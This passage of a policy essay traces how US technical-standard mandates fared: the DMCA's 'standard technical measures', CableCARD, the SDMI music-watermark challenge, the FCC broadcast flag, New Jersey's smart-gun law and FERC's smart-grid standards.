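Meanwhile, communication was moving to the internet, and the dispute began again over a packet-mode standard for wireless data. The FBI withdrew from active work on that standard in February 2003, after the committee had rejected its contributions several times. The FBI considered the resulting standard deficient, but some carriers upgraded their systems to meet it because there was no other official packet-mode standard.

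## 1998–2022: The copyright law's "standard technical measures"

Four years after the wiretap law, the U.S. Congress passed the *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (1998), which again left companies with opposing interests to agree on a technical standard, this time without a deadline or a fallback. The clause on standard technical measures is a small part of section 512, which mainly covers when an online service must pay for copyright infringement by its users.

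### The bargain in section 512

In the 1990s, online services did not know whether courts would hold them liable when a user posted a pirated song, and the damages could have ruined them. Section 512 protects a service from damages when it carries traffic, keeps temporary copies, hosts users' files or links to other sites. Courts can still order a service to take limited steps, such as removing a file or closing an account.

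In return, a service must promptly remove material when a copyright owner sends a proper notice, unless it merely carries traffic. Every service must also have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers and, under section 512(i), accommodate and not interfere with standard technical measures. A service could handle takedowns and repeat infringers by itself as soon as the law took effect, but the condition on technical measures could not apply until there was an agreement on what those measures were.

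Congress seems to have expected an agreement fairly soon. The committee handling the bill wrote in *Senate Report 105-190* that technology was "likely to be the solution to many of the issues" between the two sides. It thought they could negotiate in a recognised standards body or an ad hoc group, and cited DVD copy protection as something an ad hoc group had achieved.

DVDs were a poor guide to whether websites would negotiate with film companies. Film companies owned major patents for DVD players, which the U.S. Copyright Office, citing the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson, noted had forced other companies to negotiate. Websites needed no patent licence from a film studio to let users upload files, and after 1998 they had less to fear from lawsuits.

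Services also had a reason to be wary of any agreement. Under section 512, a service can keep its immunity without monitoring its users or searching for infringement. The U.S. Senate committee described one exception, for monitoring that is part of a standard technical measure. By agreeing to a measure, a service could therefore take on monitoring that the law did not otherwise require.

### Three tests, and who can object under each

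A tool must pass three tests to qualify as a standard technical measure. First, copyright owners and services must have developed it by "broad consensus" in an "open, fair, voluntary, multi-industry standards process". Because the process is voluntary, services can stay away, and if enough of them do, there is no broad consensus.

Opponents of a measure can also use the word "multi-industry" to object that the wrong industries took part. One software trade association told the Copyright Office that a measure should cut across all kinds of copyrighted works, while record companies and music publishers thought that one content industry and one class of online service would be enough. Under the stricter view, a tool for recognising songs would need support from photographers, who have no use for it. A literal reading of "developed" could also rule out any tool that a single company designed,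 even if it later became widely accepted.

The second test is that the measure must be available to anyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. This stops the owner of a standard from overcharging services that have to accommodate it. But it also lets the owner of a tool prevent it from becoming a standard by declining to offer it to everyone on those terms. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, therefore argued that the licensing duty should begin only after a tool becomes a standard. The Copyright Office disagreed, citing the plain wording of the law, and said an owner could block the designation of its own technology even if everyone else wanted it.

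Finally, a measure must not impose substantial costs on services or substantial burdens on their systems. Congress gave no figure, and a tool that a large video site can afford might be too expensive for a school's discussion board. Several copyright groups wanted costs weighed against the amount of infringement on each service. The Copyright Alliance worried that a test based on revenue or staff numbers would excuse small sites that were havens for piracy.

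It was even unclear what the duty to "accommodate" a measure required. Several copyright groups, including the film and record industries' associations, thought a service had to install and run the measure. Others, among them the Authors Guild and the Wikimedia Foundation, thought a service only had to avoid hindering copyright owners who used it. The Copyright Office took the middle position that a service must make it possible for copyright owners to use the measure but need not adopt it. Until Congress or a court settled this, a service that agreed to a standard could not be sure what it would have to do.

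The penalty made agreement even riskier. Suppose, using invented figures, that accommodating a measure costs a service $1 million a year, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a court finding that the service fell short. It would then lose its immunity and owe $300 million in damages. Including this legal risk, the measure costs the service an average of $4 million a year instead of $1 million. In the threat formula, c rises from 1 to 4, while the expected cost of refusing stays close to zero. A severe penalty for breaking a standard can therefore discourage companies from creating one.

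### What courts made of the clause

Courts did little to fill the gaps. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent a case back for the lower court to decide whether a copyright owner's access to a website, which the site had blocked, was a standard technical measure. In 2014 a California court found a genuine factual dispute over whether a service had interfered with such a measure by stripping copyright information from image files. Judge Walker of the Second Circuit reviewed these and other cases in 2019 and found little guidance in them.

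Walker was writing separately in *BWP Media v. Polyvore*, a case about a website whose users clipped pictures from elsewhere on the internet. The plaintiff argued that Polyvore had interfered with a standard technical measure by altering the pictures' metadata, the information about a picture stored in its file. Its main evidence was a set of 2010 guidelines from Adobe, Apple, Canon, Microsoft, Nokia and Sony. Walker replied that six technology companies did not amount to a consensus of copyright owners and services. The guidelines also described preserving metadata as a goal and deleting it as a possible "legitimate design choice".

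Walker put the burden of proving that a standard existed on the copyright owner. He also wrote that Congress had not left courts to "simply pronounce out of thin air" that an industry had one. If other judges agree, a copyright owner cannot replace the missing fallback with a lawsuit, however common a practice becomes.

The Second Circuit took that approach again in *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.*, decided in 2026. Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs, automatically removes the metadata from every image that contributors upload. It said it did this mainly to avoid computer viruses and the spread of personal information. McGucken, a photographer, argued that the practice interfered with a standard technical measure. His expert said that photographers rely on metadata to organise and track their work, but the court wanted evidence of a consensus and of a multi-industry process that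 had produced it. The court ruled for Shutterstock on this point, though it sent the infringement claims back on other grounds.

The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Pre-Publication Content Moderation Can Disqualify Services from the DMCA 512(c) Safe Harbor* that metadata does not meet the statutory definition, and that "nothing does". Some copyright owners no longer make this argument. Internet Cases' *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward* describes a ruling for Pinterest against a photographer who had embedded metadata in his pictures but did not argue that the metadata was a standard technical measure.

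### Content ID and other private tools

Large services dealt with piracy without waiting for a standard. YouTube built Content ID, which makes a fingerprint of each reference copy a copyright owner supplies. The fingerprint is based on features such as tempo, pitch or colour, so the system can recognise a song even if the uploaded file has a misleading name. The copyright owner can block a match or earn money from it.

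Fingerprinting spread quickly. Gallo (2011), in *The (Im)possibility of "Standard Technical Measures" for UGC Websites*, found that all major copyright owners and user-upload sites were using it in some form, with no explicit agreement between them. Watermarking was much less common. Unlike fingerprinting, it would have required someone to mark all existing works, and services would have needed a separate system to detect the marks.

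Gallo argued that such universal use should count as a broad consensus, and that a few holdouts should not be able to prevent it. Widespread use would also be initial evidence that the technology was available on fair terms and not too expensive. Looking at use is a sensible way to find out what an industry accepts, but it is hard to reconcile with a law that requires a standards process. Widespread use is also weak evidence of access, because every large company may use a tool that small sites cannot afford and small creators cannot get.

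Access became the main complaint about Content ID. In 2020 the composer Maria Schneider sued YouTube, arguing that it gave powerful copyright owners access to the system and left everyone else to search for copies by hand. Tubefilter's *Lawsuit from Grammy winner claims that YouTube's copyright systems reduce the value* (2022) reported her claim that YouTube approved 5% of applicants or fewer. A plaintiff's figure needs some caution, but YouTube does restrict the system, typically to owners who face repeated infringement. In May 2023 a judge refused to let Schneider sue on behalf of tens of thousands of other copyright owners, according to Radio X's *YouTube Won't Face Copyright Class Action Over Anti-Piracy Tools, Judge Rules* (2023).

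Services also control how copyright owners can use private tools. The Copyright Alliance complained that Meta's Rights Manager sometimes showed copyright owners only a blurred image of a possible match, so they could not tell whether the use was lawful before demanding its removal. Many services blocked the automated crawlers that copyright owners use to search for copies. If those crawlers were a standard technical measure, a service that blocked them would risk losing its immunity.

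A service that builds such a tool does not have to use it for everybody. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Athos Overseas Limited Corp. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2026), a film company argued that YouTube's matching technology let it find and remove other copies of the films in the company's takedown notices. The court upheld YouTube's immunity. The law firm Fenwick's *No Red Flags Here* explains that a duty to search for those copies would have conflicted with the rule that immunity does not depend on monitoring. That rule has an exception for standard technical measures, so YouTube could have lost some of this protection if Content ID had become one.

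### The Copyright Office investigates

The Copyright Office spent five years studying section 512 before it reported in May 2020. It concluded that the balance Congress intended had been "tilted askew", although it did not recommend wholesale changes. It suggested that Congress might broaden the definition of standard technical measures so that nobody could read it as requiring agreement from every industry on the internet. It also raised the possibility of gaining authority to oversee the development of these measures.

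Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy then asked how to get standards adopted. The Office held three online discussions in September 2020 and, after a further request from the senators in June 2021, opened two inquiries. One, from December 2021, covered tools that companies use voluntarily. The other, from April 2022, covered standard technical measures and drew 57 comments from copyright owners, online services, libraries, internet users and others. The inquiry into voluntary tools drew nearly 6,000 comments, many of them opposed to technical mandates, according to an open letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank.

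Copyright owners disagreed with each other as well as with technology companies. Some individual creators told the Copyright Office that automated tools often misidentified their work as infringing, and that they could not afford to fight the claims. They feared that official standards would lead more services to install such tools. Other small creators wanted standards because they hoped to gain access to tools that only large companies could use.

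In its letter to the senators of December 2022, the Copyright Office recommended three amendments:

- Besides clarifying that substantial agreement is enough, Congress should require it only from the industries that a measure directly affects. Photographers would then have no say over a tool for sound recordings.
- It should replace "developed" with "designated", so that a tool from one company could qualify if copyright owners and services later accepted it.
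- It should list factors for judging whether a cost or burden is substantial, such as the amount of infringement on the service.

These changes would remove some poor reasons for rejecting a tool but would not give a service a reason to accept one. The Copyright Office acknowledged that groups could still block a measure by withholding agreement, and it expected its clarification of "consensus" to lower the threshold only slightly. It was open to replacing the loss of immunity with a milder penalty or a reward, which might have been more effective. But nobody had offered a concrete proposal, and many commenters opposed changing the condition.

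### Did services block a standard, or was there nothing to agree on?

Copyright owners blame services' incentive to withhold agreement. The Copyright Alliance argued that services protect their immunity by staying away from the process and then pointing to the lack of consensus. Senator Thom Tillis' office made the same argument in *Myths v. Facts*, writing that a major service controls whether it faces liability because it can "destroy consensus by choosing not to participate". On this account, the large services' own matching systems show that engineering was not the obstacle.

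The opposing argument is that a consensus test is supposed to reject bad proposals. *Consensus, Not Command*, a paper by Nicholas Garcia, policy counsel at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, credits the test with avoiding outdated mandates, needless costs and harm to free expression. In their open letter, the R Street Institute and 31 other signatories attributed the lack of standards largely to the diversity of the internet, where services range from video platforms to encyclopedias and craft markets. Some services receive so few complaints that staff can review each one. Library groups and Amazon added that copyright owners already had separate legal protection against people who break digital locks or remove copyright information.

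A fingerprint can show that a video contains 20 seconds of a song, but it cannot determine whether the use is lawful criticism or parody, and better matching does not solve this problem. This is a strong argument against a standard that blocks uploads automatically, but a weaker one against a standard that only tells the copyright owner where a work appears. Section 512(i) covers tools that "identify" works as well as tools that "protect" them. An identification tool can still create a legal risk for a service. One vendor warned that a service might accidentally break the tool when changing its software and so lose its immunity.

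Immature technology is the weakest of the four explanations for the lack of a standard for music and video. It may explain the first years after 1998, but by 2010 large sites were using fingerprinting every day. The success of a music tool is little evidence that similar tools would work for text, photographs or software code, which pose different problems.

Differing needs explain more, since no single tool could suit every kind of work and service. Consistent with this, some industries developed their own formats. A trade group for digital music services cited DDEX, a process used across the music industry, but conceded to the Copyright Office that it was not "multi-industry". News organisations had a standard for adding information to photographs. But differing needs do not explain why companies never turned fingerprinting into a standard for music or video alone, where copyright owners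 and large services had already found a technology that worked for them. The wording of the law may be part of the reason, since a standard for one industry might not have counted.

Private deals clearly reduced the pressure for a standard. Large copyright owners had access to tools, and many of the complaints came from people who did not. But the large owners were still interested in a standard, and in 2022 the film, record and publishing associations all supported having the government designate measures. The film association worried, however, that an official standard could become a "lowest common denominator" and weaken better tools that services had adopted voluntarily, which suggests it valued its existing arrangements.

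The remaining explanation is that services had an incentive to withhold agreement, which fits the case well but is hard to prove. Services could refuse without penalty, and the Copyright Office accepted that section 512(i) "may inadvertently discourage" them from cooperating. But the Office's account of the dispute gives no example of services voting down a finished draft that copyright owners had submitted to a standards body. Copyright owners may have seen little reason to write one, because they thought services would never agree or because private tools were serving them well enough.

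Most likely, differing needs ruled out a universal standard, and the freedom to refuse removed the pressure to agree on narrower ones. Public Knowledge is right that a consensus test can screen out bad technology, but a good tool could fail this law's test as easily as a bad one, so the absence of a standard does not show that the test was working.

### The SMART Copyright Act

Tillis and Leahy's SMART Copyright Act of 2022 would have removed the veto. The bill kept an amended version of the voluntary scheme and added a separate category of "designated technical measures". Every three years the government, in practice the Copyright Office, would have considered which existing tools should be available to everyone. Services that host users' material would have had to make "commercially reasonable" efforts to accommodate the designated tools.

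The bill would also have changed the penalty. According to the Office of Senator Thom Tillis, the new process would not have affected a service's immunity under section 512. A service that ignored a designated measure would instead have faced a separate claim, with no damages for innocent violations. The government could have exempted whole types of service, and the Copyright Office would have gained a chief technology advisor and a chief economist. In the earlier example, the bill would have reduced the legal risk of having a standard, and refusal would no longer have prevented one.

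Opponents attacked almost every part of this plan. The R Street Institute and its co-signatories, including Etsy, Pinterest, Vimeo, Creative Commons, library associations and law professors, predicted in their letter that determined infringers would find a way around each measure within months. They also predicted that services would spend their money on the official tool and on litigation that resumed every three years, and that vendors would lobby to have their own products chosen. This last danger is serious because designation would guarantee a market for the winning technology.

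The signatories also argued that the bill conflicted with the federal policy of relying on voluntary consensus standards. This is less convincing because the policy makes an exception when no suitable consensus standard exists. Their strongest argument was that the Copyright Office had no engineering expertise, but would have to judge a tool's effects on security, privacy and competition before designating it.

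The Copyright Office largely agreed. It had raised the idea of a regulatory role in 2020, but in December 2022 it told the senators that giving it the power to designate measures was "not viable in practice". It lacked the money and the breadth of technical knowledge, and did not expect the likely increases in staff and budget to be enough. Some supporters had suggested that it could draw on other agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement and standards laboratory. The Office also declined to recommend repealing section 512(i), because the clause had not been shown to cause harm and might still be useful.

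The bill was still pending in both chambers when the Office sent its letter, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. Because the bill lasted less than a year and the agency that would have carried it out did not want the job, it was a poor test of whether a threat would have made services negotiate.

The December 2022 letter is the latest step listed on the U.S. Copyright Office's public page about the inquiry, *Standard Technical Measures and Section 512*. Congress had still not changed the definition when the Second Circuit decided the Shutterstock case in 2026, and the court applied the original wording, including the requirement that copyright owners and services had "developed" the measure together.

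## 1996–2020: Cable boxes, music watermarks and the broadcast flag

Copyright owners and online services apparently never had a finished draft standard to vote on under section 512(i). In three other disputes from the same years, media and electronics companies had specifications to argue about. They adopted one for cable boxes, tested several for music and agreed on part of one for broadcast television. None of these did what its sponsors had hoped, and the reasons differed.

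### The CableCARD

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, the source of the V-chip rules, also required the FCC, under section 629, to make sure that people could buy the devices they use to watch cable and satellite television from companies unconnected with their television provider. Congress had in mind the thriving retail market for telephones. It also forbade any rule that would jeopardise the security of the programmes.

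Cable operators scrambled their channels in different ways, so a manufacturer could not build one box for the whole country. In 1998 the FCC told operators to separate the security function from the rest of the box. The operator would supply a module that unscrambled its channels, and any company could build a television or recorder to hold it. The FCC left the specification to industry, relying on companies' assurances that they would agree "in a timely fashion", according to its *Expanding Consumers' Video Navigation Choices* (2016). The timetable allowed for OpenCable, a cable industry project, to adopt standards first, according to the law firm DWT's *FCC Adopts Rules for Retail Availability of Navigation Devices* (1998).

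Cable and electronics companies took more than four years to agree. In December 2002 they signed a memorandum on the CableCARD, a removable security card, and in October 2003 the FCC wrote the standard into its rules. Manufacturers had products in the shops within a year.

Those products could receive signals but could not send requests back to the cable company, so their owners could not use them to order video on demand. Operators later began to use switched digital video, which sends certain channels only when a box requests them, so the products had trouble with some ordinary channels too.

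Cable operators had a good deal of control over the card. Its interface specification came from CableLabs, which also certified products and licensed the technology. NCTA (2012), the cable operators' trade association, described CableLabs as the industry's research consortium, with more than 40 operators as members. Electronics makers complained that the licence let CableLabs add new requirements whenever it considered them critical to preventing harm to the network. But Ceton, a newer manufacturer, told the FCC that CableLabs "goes to extremes to be impartial". In 2010 the FCC barred CableLabs from rejecting a one-way product that met the official checklist, but for security reasons let it keep control over certifying the cards themselves.

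### One card in two kinds of box

The FCC had foreseen that operators might neglect a card that only their competitors used. Its 1998 rules therefore banned operators from supplying new boxes with built-in security, so that they would have to rely on the separate module too. The FCC twice postponed the ban, from January 2005 to July 2007. Operators challenged it in court three times and lost each time.

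In the three years after the ban took effect, operators supplied more than 22.75 million boxes with CableCARDs installed. Retail devices contained 531,000 cards, about one in 44 of the total, according to the FCC's *Implementation of Section 304 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2010). The card evidently worked at scale when operators depended on it. However, this comparison tests only the card. Operators' boxes could also handle two-way services, which made them better products than most retail devices.

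Retail customers also had more trouble getting started. Many operators insisted on sending a technician to install the card in the customer's home. The FCC found that operators often did the job poorly, but it could not tell whether they lacked practice or were reluctant to help a competitor's product. Most people who owned a device with a card slot seem to have done without a card. Manufacturers shipped at least six million such devices, and more than 15 million by one report, but in 2015 the nine largest operators had only 618,000 cards in customers' own equipment.

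The ban probably came too late to help, because most television makers had given up on the card by the time operators had to use it. By 2010, 605 one-way models had passed certification or verification, but only 37 of them since July 2007.

The talks on a two-way standard offer a rough test of what a threat of regulation can achieve. The FCC had expected the companies to follow their 2002 agreement with a second one for two-way devices, but by June 2007 they had not. The FCC then asked for comments on competing proposals, a step towards choosing one itself. By June 2008 the six largest operators and many manufacturers had agreed on a system called tru2way. Few retail devices used it. One complaint was that CableLabs made manufacturers put cable services in a "walled garden", with an interface separate from the rest of the device. As in Segerson and Miceli's model, a moderate threat seems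 to have produced an agreement that required little of the operators.

### The 2016 proposal and the end of the rules

In 2013 an appeals court struck down the CableCARD standard along with the FCC's rules on how far satellite companies could limit the recording of programmes. The court held that section 629 did not authorise the recording rules, and it threw out the card standard too because the FCC had argued that the rules were inseparable from the rest of its 2003 package, as the FCC's *Expanding Consumers' Video Navigation Choices* (2020) recounts. Operators kept using the cards because the 1998 duty to separate security was still in force.

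Congress then repealed the ban on built-in security, effective December 2015. The same law required the FCC to appoint a committee of technical experts to recommend a downloadable replacement for the card. The 19-member committee reported in August 2015 with two rival plans. Operators wanted customers to use the operators' own apps, which would leave operators in control of what viewers saw on screen. Electronics companies wanted standard protocols that would let them design their own menus and search tools. The committee split along the same lines over security.

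Cable operators were losing very little by waiting, because they already had apps and nearly all their customers still rented boxes. The dispute therefore only looked like a war of attrition.

In February 2016 the FCC voted 3–2 to propose its own solution. The proposal would have required operators to supply three streams of information to other companies' devices: what was on, what the customer was allowed to do with it, and the programmes themselves. Operators could have used any published format that met the specifications of an open standards body. The FCC argued that device makers must be able to work without operators' permission, because operators sold competing products and had an "incentive to withhold permission". It cited a survey by two senators, in which about 99% of customers rented their boxes and the average household paid more than $231 a year in rental fees. NCTA called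 the survey misleading about costs and profits.

Television companies and the U.S. Copyright Office objected that the proposal would interfere with programme licences. For example, a network's contract might fix its channel position, which a device with its own menus could ignore. The cable industry also offered free apps in place of rented boxes. A year later, the threat of regulation had gone and the app plan "seems to have disappeared", according to an article quoted in Techdirt's *FCC Formally Kills Rules That Would Have Brought Competition To The Cable Box* (2020).

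Operators went on building apps, which suggests that their offer was not only a way to prevent a rule. By 2020 the nine largest television providers had apps that worked on hundreds of millions of customers' own devices, according to NCTA figures that the FCC accepted. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, firms act first to weaken the case for legislation, but competition from streaming services gave operators a reason to build apps even without the threat of a rule. The apps still left operators in control of the menus, an arrangement the FCC had considered inadequate in 2016.

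In September 2020 the FCC, under a different majority, abandoned the 2016 proposal and ended the rules on supporting CableCARDs in retail devices. The four largest operators then had about 456,000 CableCARDs in retail devices, while NCTA had put the number in operators' own boxes at tens of millions.

The FCC blamed weak consumer demand for retail devices. This explanation is partly circular, since few people would want a box that is hard to set up and cannot show everything they pay for. Incentives were the main obstacle. Technology limited what a retail box could do, but the companies agreed on a two-way system within a year of the FCC's intervention, and the court ruling came after most manufacturers had left the market. Section 629 let the FCC require operators to support a competitor's box, but making them support it well was much harder.

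### A watermark for music

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) had no law behind it. Record and technology companies formed it in late 1998, when MP3 files were spreading quickly. About 200 companies each paid $20,000 a year to take part, according to CBS News' *Digital Music Protection Plan Fizzles*. They wanted to create players and software that would accept legitimate music and reject pirated copies.

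The plan had two phases. In the first, record companies could put a watermark on new CDs and downloads to signal that the listener's software needed an upgrade before it would copy a protected song. In the second, the upgraded software would screen music for signs of piracy.

A screen of this kind can use two watermarks, a robust one that survives compression and a fragile one that does not. If someone copies a song from a marked CD, compresses it and shares it online, the file keeps the robust mark but loses the fragile one. A player can detect this and reject the file. A song with no mark would pass the screen, including any song from the CDs that people already owned.

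In September 2000 SDMI gave the public about three weeks to defeat six candidate technologies, four of them watermarks (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001, *Reading Between the Lines*). SDMI apparently intended the other two to stop people from compiling CDs of songs from different albums. For each watermark, entrants received a marked song and had to send back a version that sounded the same but contained no detectable mark. An online checker reported whether they had succeeded.

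Craver and colleagues, a team that included researchers from Princeton and Rice, got past the checker for all four watermarks. They reached no firm result on the other two technologies, because the checker for one malfunctioned throughout the challenge and SDMI supplied no music to analyse for the other.

SDMI counted far fewer successes. Salon's *SDMI* (2000) reported that entrants had got past the checker for all three watermarks still under review in November 2000, but that the attacks on two of them had failed SDMI's further tests of sound quality and repeatability. HITS Daily Double, a music trade publication, reported that only two of 447 entries succeeded, both against the same technology.

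The difference lies mainly in what counts as success. Craver and colleagues acknowledged a debate over whether their altered songs sounded good enough to expert listeners, but were confident they could improve the sound with more marked music to study. They had also turned down a share of the prize money, because accepting it meant promising not to discuss their findings. Their result is more useful for deciding whether to build a watermark into millions of players, because a real pirate would have had more than three weeks and would not have needed to satisfy expert listeners. Pirates could also have used a compliant player as a detector to test altered files, and public detectors for AI watermarks carry the same risk.

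Before the team could present its paper, the Recording Industry Association of America sent a letter threatening to sue. It later backed off, and its general counsel called the letter a mistake. The paper came out in August 2001.

### Why the music venture ended

By August 2001 SDMI had stopped looking for a watermark. Its members had spent months comparing the proposals on sound quality, efficiency and resistance to attack, according to a statement published by The Register. At a meeting in Amsterdam in May, they announced that they had not reached consensus on any combination of the proposals. SDMI's spokesman, Paul Jessop, said that adoption required support "pretty close to unanimity", the trade magazine TWICE reported. Most standards bodies require less agreement. Members planned to discuss the group's future in September but postponed the meeting. TWICE's *SDMI Indefinitely Postpones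 A Reevaluation Of Its Future* quotes a spokeswoman who thought it "premature to meet with the marketplace in flux".

Leonardo Chiariglione, SDMI's former executive director, wrote in *Opening Content Protection* that none of the submitted technologies had met the original requirements, one of which was that expert listeners should not notice the watermark. A former director might prefer this technical explanation to one about quarrelling members, but it fits the evidence fairly well. Record companies wanted a watermark and had several to choose from, yet they did not back one.

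Technology was therefore the main obstacle for the watermark, at least in 2001. But a better watermark would soon have conflicted with player manufacturers' incentives. People wanted devices that played the MP3 files they already had, and SDMI could not bind companies that did not join. Santosh Patel, president of a small player company that never joined, told CBS News that he did not want to make a player limited to copy-protected music.

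Private deals had also weakened support for a common standard. Technology companies had developed their own protection systems, and record companies had adopted different ones for their download services. As a result, customers could not play songs from one service in another's software or on popular portable players.

Senator Ernest Hollings proposed a bill that would have required by law that every "interactive digital device" sold in the United States block unauthorised copying. If companies could not agree on a method within two years, the government would have chosen one. Congress never passed the bill, but film companies and broadcasters were already pursuing a narrower rule for television.

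### The broadcast flag

A cable operator scrambles its channels and can prevent any device that does not meet its conditions from unscrambling them. Broadcasters of free television have no such control because they send their signal unscrambled. As digital television arrived, film companies feared that viewers would put high-quality copies of broadcast programmes on the internet. They wanted broadcasters to add a broadcast flag, a short code that instructs a receiver not to redistribute the programme. Manufacturers could ignore the code, so the plan needed either a law or the agreement of every company that made receivers.

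The scheme came largely from a private-sector technical effort, according to Mondaq's *Court Refuses to Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag*. An industry working group, the Broadcast Protection Discussion Subgroup, reported in June 2002 that it had broad agreement on using the flag as a signal. Its members had not agreed on what a receiver would have to do when it detected the flag, or on how to approve the protection technologies receivers could use. Those open questions, rather than the choice of signal, would determine the cost to manufacturers. Philips and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, were among the dissenters.

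The FCC began considering the broadcast flag in August 2002 and received thousands of comments. Film companies and broadcasters warned that without protection the most valuable programmes would move to pay television. Opponents replied that technical limits made widespread copying over the internet unlikely and that the flag would protect programmes poorly. The FCC conceded that the threat "is not imminent" but thought it should act before any harm occurred.

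In November 2003 the FCC ordered manufacturers to make all digital television receivers obey the flag from 1 July 2005. Broadcasters could choose whether to use it, as Converge Digest reported. The FCC also set up an interim process for approving protection technologies, which temporarily settled one of the questions that had divided the industry group. Two commissioners dissented in part because broadcasters could flag material already in the public domain. One of them, Michael Copps, also objected to flagging news and to the lack of privacy safeguards.

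Library and consumer groups challenged the order, and an appeals court struck it down on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the deadline. Congress had never passed a law about the flag, so the FCC had relied on its "ancillary" jurisdiction, an implied power to make rules that help it carry out the duties Congress has given it. In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, Edwards (2005) wrote for the court that this power covers only subjects within the FCC's general authority over communication by wire or radio. The court held that the flag rules fell outside that authority because a receiver acts on the flag after the broadcast has arrived.

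The FCC argued that the law's definition of communication included the apparatus used to receive it. Edwards replied that the definition covered apparatus only while it was taking part in a transmission, and that the FCC had never claimed a wider power in seventy years. Philips had told the FCC that if the agency already had authority over all consumer electronics, Congress would not have needed to pass separate laws giving it power over particular features, as Congress had done for caption decoders and the V-chip.

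Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy had given the FCC some warning of this outcome. She voted for the order but expressed concern about the agency's jurisdiction, and hoped any court review would come before the rules took effect.

To bring the case, the library groups had to show that the flag would harm at least one of their members. They cited North Carolina State University, where librarians helped a professor put short, password-protected clips from a Spanish-language television programme online for a distance-learning course. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful. The court found a substantial probability that the flag would have prevented this use. It decided the case on the FCC's authority, so it did not rule on whether the flag also conflicted with copyright law.

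The broadcast flag failed mainly because it lacked legal authority. Manufacturers had little to gain from it, but a valid order would have applied to all of them at once, as the caption law did. The flag was also technically simple, though nobody learned whether it would have reduced copying. American broadcasters completed the main switch to digital television in June 2009 without it, and they kept showing popular programmes in high definition.

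## 2002–2026: Smart guns, the power grid and browser privacy signals

The FCC set a date for the broadcast flag but lacked the authority to enforce it. Legislatures that have the authority sometimes leave the date open, so that a duty begins only when a suitable standard or product exists. The European Commission proposed something similar in 2025 for parts of the EU's AI Act. Such a trigger clause gives anyone who dislikes the duty a reason to keep the technology from appearing, though it seems fair because nobody has to use technology that isn't available yet. In terms of the threat formula, a trigger clause adds to the burden of agreeing, unlike a fallback, which adds to the burden of refusing.

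### New Jersey's handgun law

A personalised handgun, or smart gun, is one that only an authorised user can fire, for instance because it recognises a fingerprint. Supporters hope such guns will prevent accidents involving children and make stolen guns useless. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* (2002), the state's licensed dealers would have to stop selling all other handguns within a set period after personalised ones became available. That period was two to three years, according to *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, a summary by the gun-control group Giffords.

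The clock started once personalised handguns counted as available. The New Jersey Legislature's *2017 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2017) required only that a manufacturer had delivered one production model, not a prototype, to one dealer "in New Jersey or any other state". A delivery to a shop across the country could therefore change what every shop in New Jersey could sell. Opponents could keep the clock from starting by persuading a few dealers elsewhere not to stock the gun, without winning a vote in the state legislature.

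In 2014 two American dealers backed away from selling the iP1, a pistol made by the German company Armatix that fired only when it was close to a matching wristwatch. In February the Washington Post reported that the Oak Tree Gun Club, near Los Angeles, was offering the pistol. Gun owners reacted angrily, and the club denied offering it. In early May a Maryland dealer, Andy Raymond, announced that he would stock it, then dropped the plan within about a day after callers threatened his life. Critics objected that a sale in Maryland would set off the ban in New Jersey. Loretta Weinberg, the state senator behind the New Jersey law, offered to seek its repeal if the National Rifle Association promised not to obstruct smart guns.

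That November the state's acting Attorney General decided that the iP1 would not have started the law's countdown anyway. The gun did not meet the legal definition, because anyone could fire it while the watch was within range. The dealers could hardly have known this in the spring, and people can fear a vague rule as much as one that clearly applies.

The law was not the only obstacle to smart guns. Smith & Wesson had faced a boycott in 2000, before the law existed, after promising the Clinton administration to develop them as part of a wider agreement. Even a better gun than the iP1 might therefore have met a boycott. The iP1 also had problems that might have hurt its sales without any opposition. It cost about $1,800 with its watch, and in 2017 a security researcher showed that cheap magnets could make it fire without the watch. The trigger clause added to these obstacles by giving people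 in New Jersey a reason to object to a sale in Maryland.

In July 2019 New Jersey replaced the mandate with *NJ S101* (2019), which set up a commission to write performance standards and approve personalised handguns. Dealers' duty still depends on a product being available, but they only have to stock an approved model and can keep selling everything else. The commission now decides when the duty starts, rather than a shop in another state. Both changes weaken the reason to attack the first seller. In 2023 the Colorado company Biofire began taking orders for a pistol that recognises fingerprints and faces, though improvements in sensors since 2014 may explain this better than the change in the law.

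### Smart-grid standards

In the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, Congress let a regulator decide when the trigger had been met. The act told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to coordinate standards that would let equipment across the electricity grid exchange data. Once NIST's work had led to "sufficient consensus", in the words quoted by Power Magazine, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, had to start a rulemaking to adopt the standards. As with "broad consensus" in the copyright law, Congress did not say how much was enough.

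NIST sent FERC five families of international standards in October 2010. *FERC and the five IEC Standard Families* (NettedAutomation, 2011) lists them by number. They covered data exchange between control centres, the equipment inside substations, common formats for describing the grid, and the security of this traffic. The specifications were already published, so FERC only had to decide whether to adopt them.

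Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Techno-Regulation* (2011) described the proposal as "dead in the water" after FERC held a technical conference on 31 January 2011. On 19 July, FERC found insufficient consensus and declined to start a rulemaking. It noted that commenters were nearly unanimous against adopting the standards at that time, citing weaknesses in cybersecurity and the unintended effects of adopting individual standards too early.

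These were serious reasons. If a compulsory standard had a security flaw, utilities would have to install equipment with that flaw. A rule could also freeze specifications that engineers were still improving. Even NettedAutomation, a consultancy that specialises in these standards, welcomed the chance to gain more experience with them before any mandate.

But many of the objectors did not object to the standards themselves. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association, NEMA (2011), praised FERC's decision and pointed out that a number of its members already made products to standards in NIST's catalogue. GoGeomatics' *FERC decides not to mandate NIST smart grid standards* (2011) reported that NIST also supported the order and thought it unnecessary for FERC to mandate the standards. A company could therefore like a standard, build to it and still oppose a rule requiring it, and that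 opposition counted as a lack of consensus. Under such a test, a standard needs broad support for making it mandatory, which is much harder to get than support for its voluntary use.

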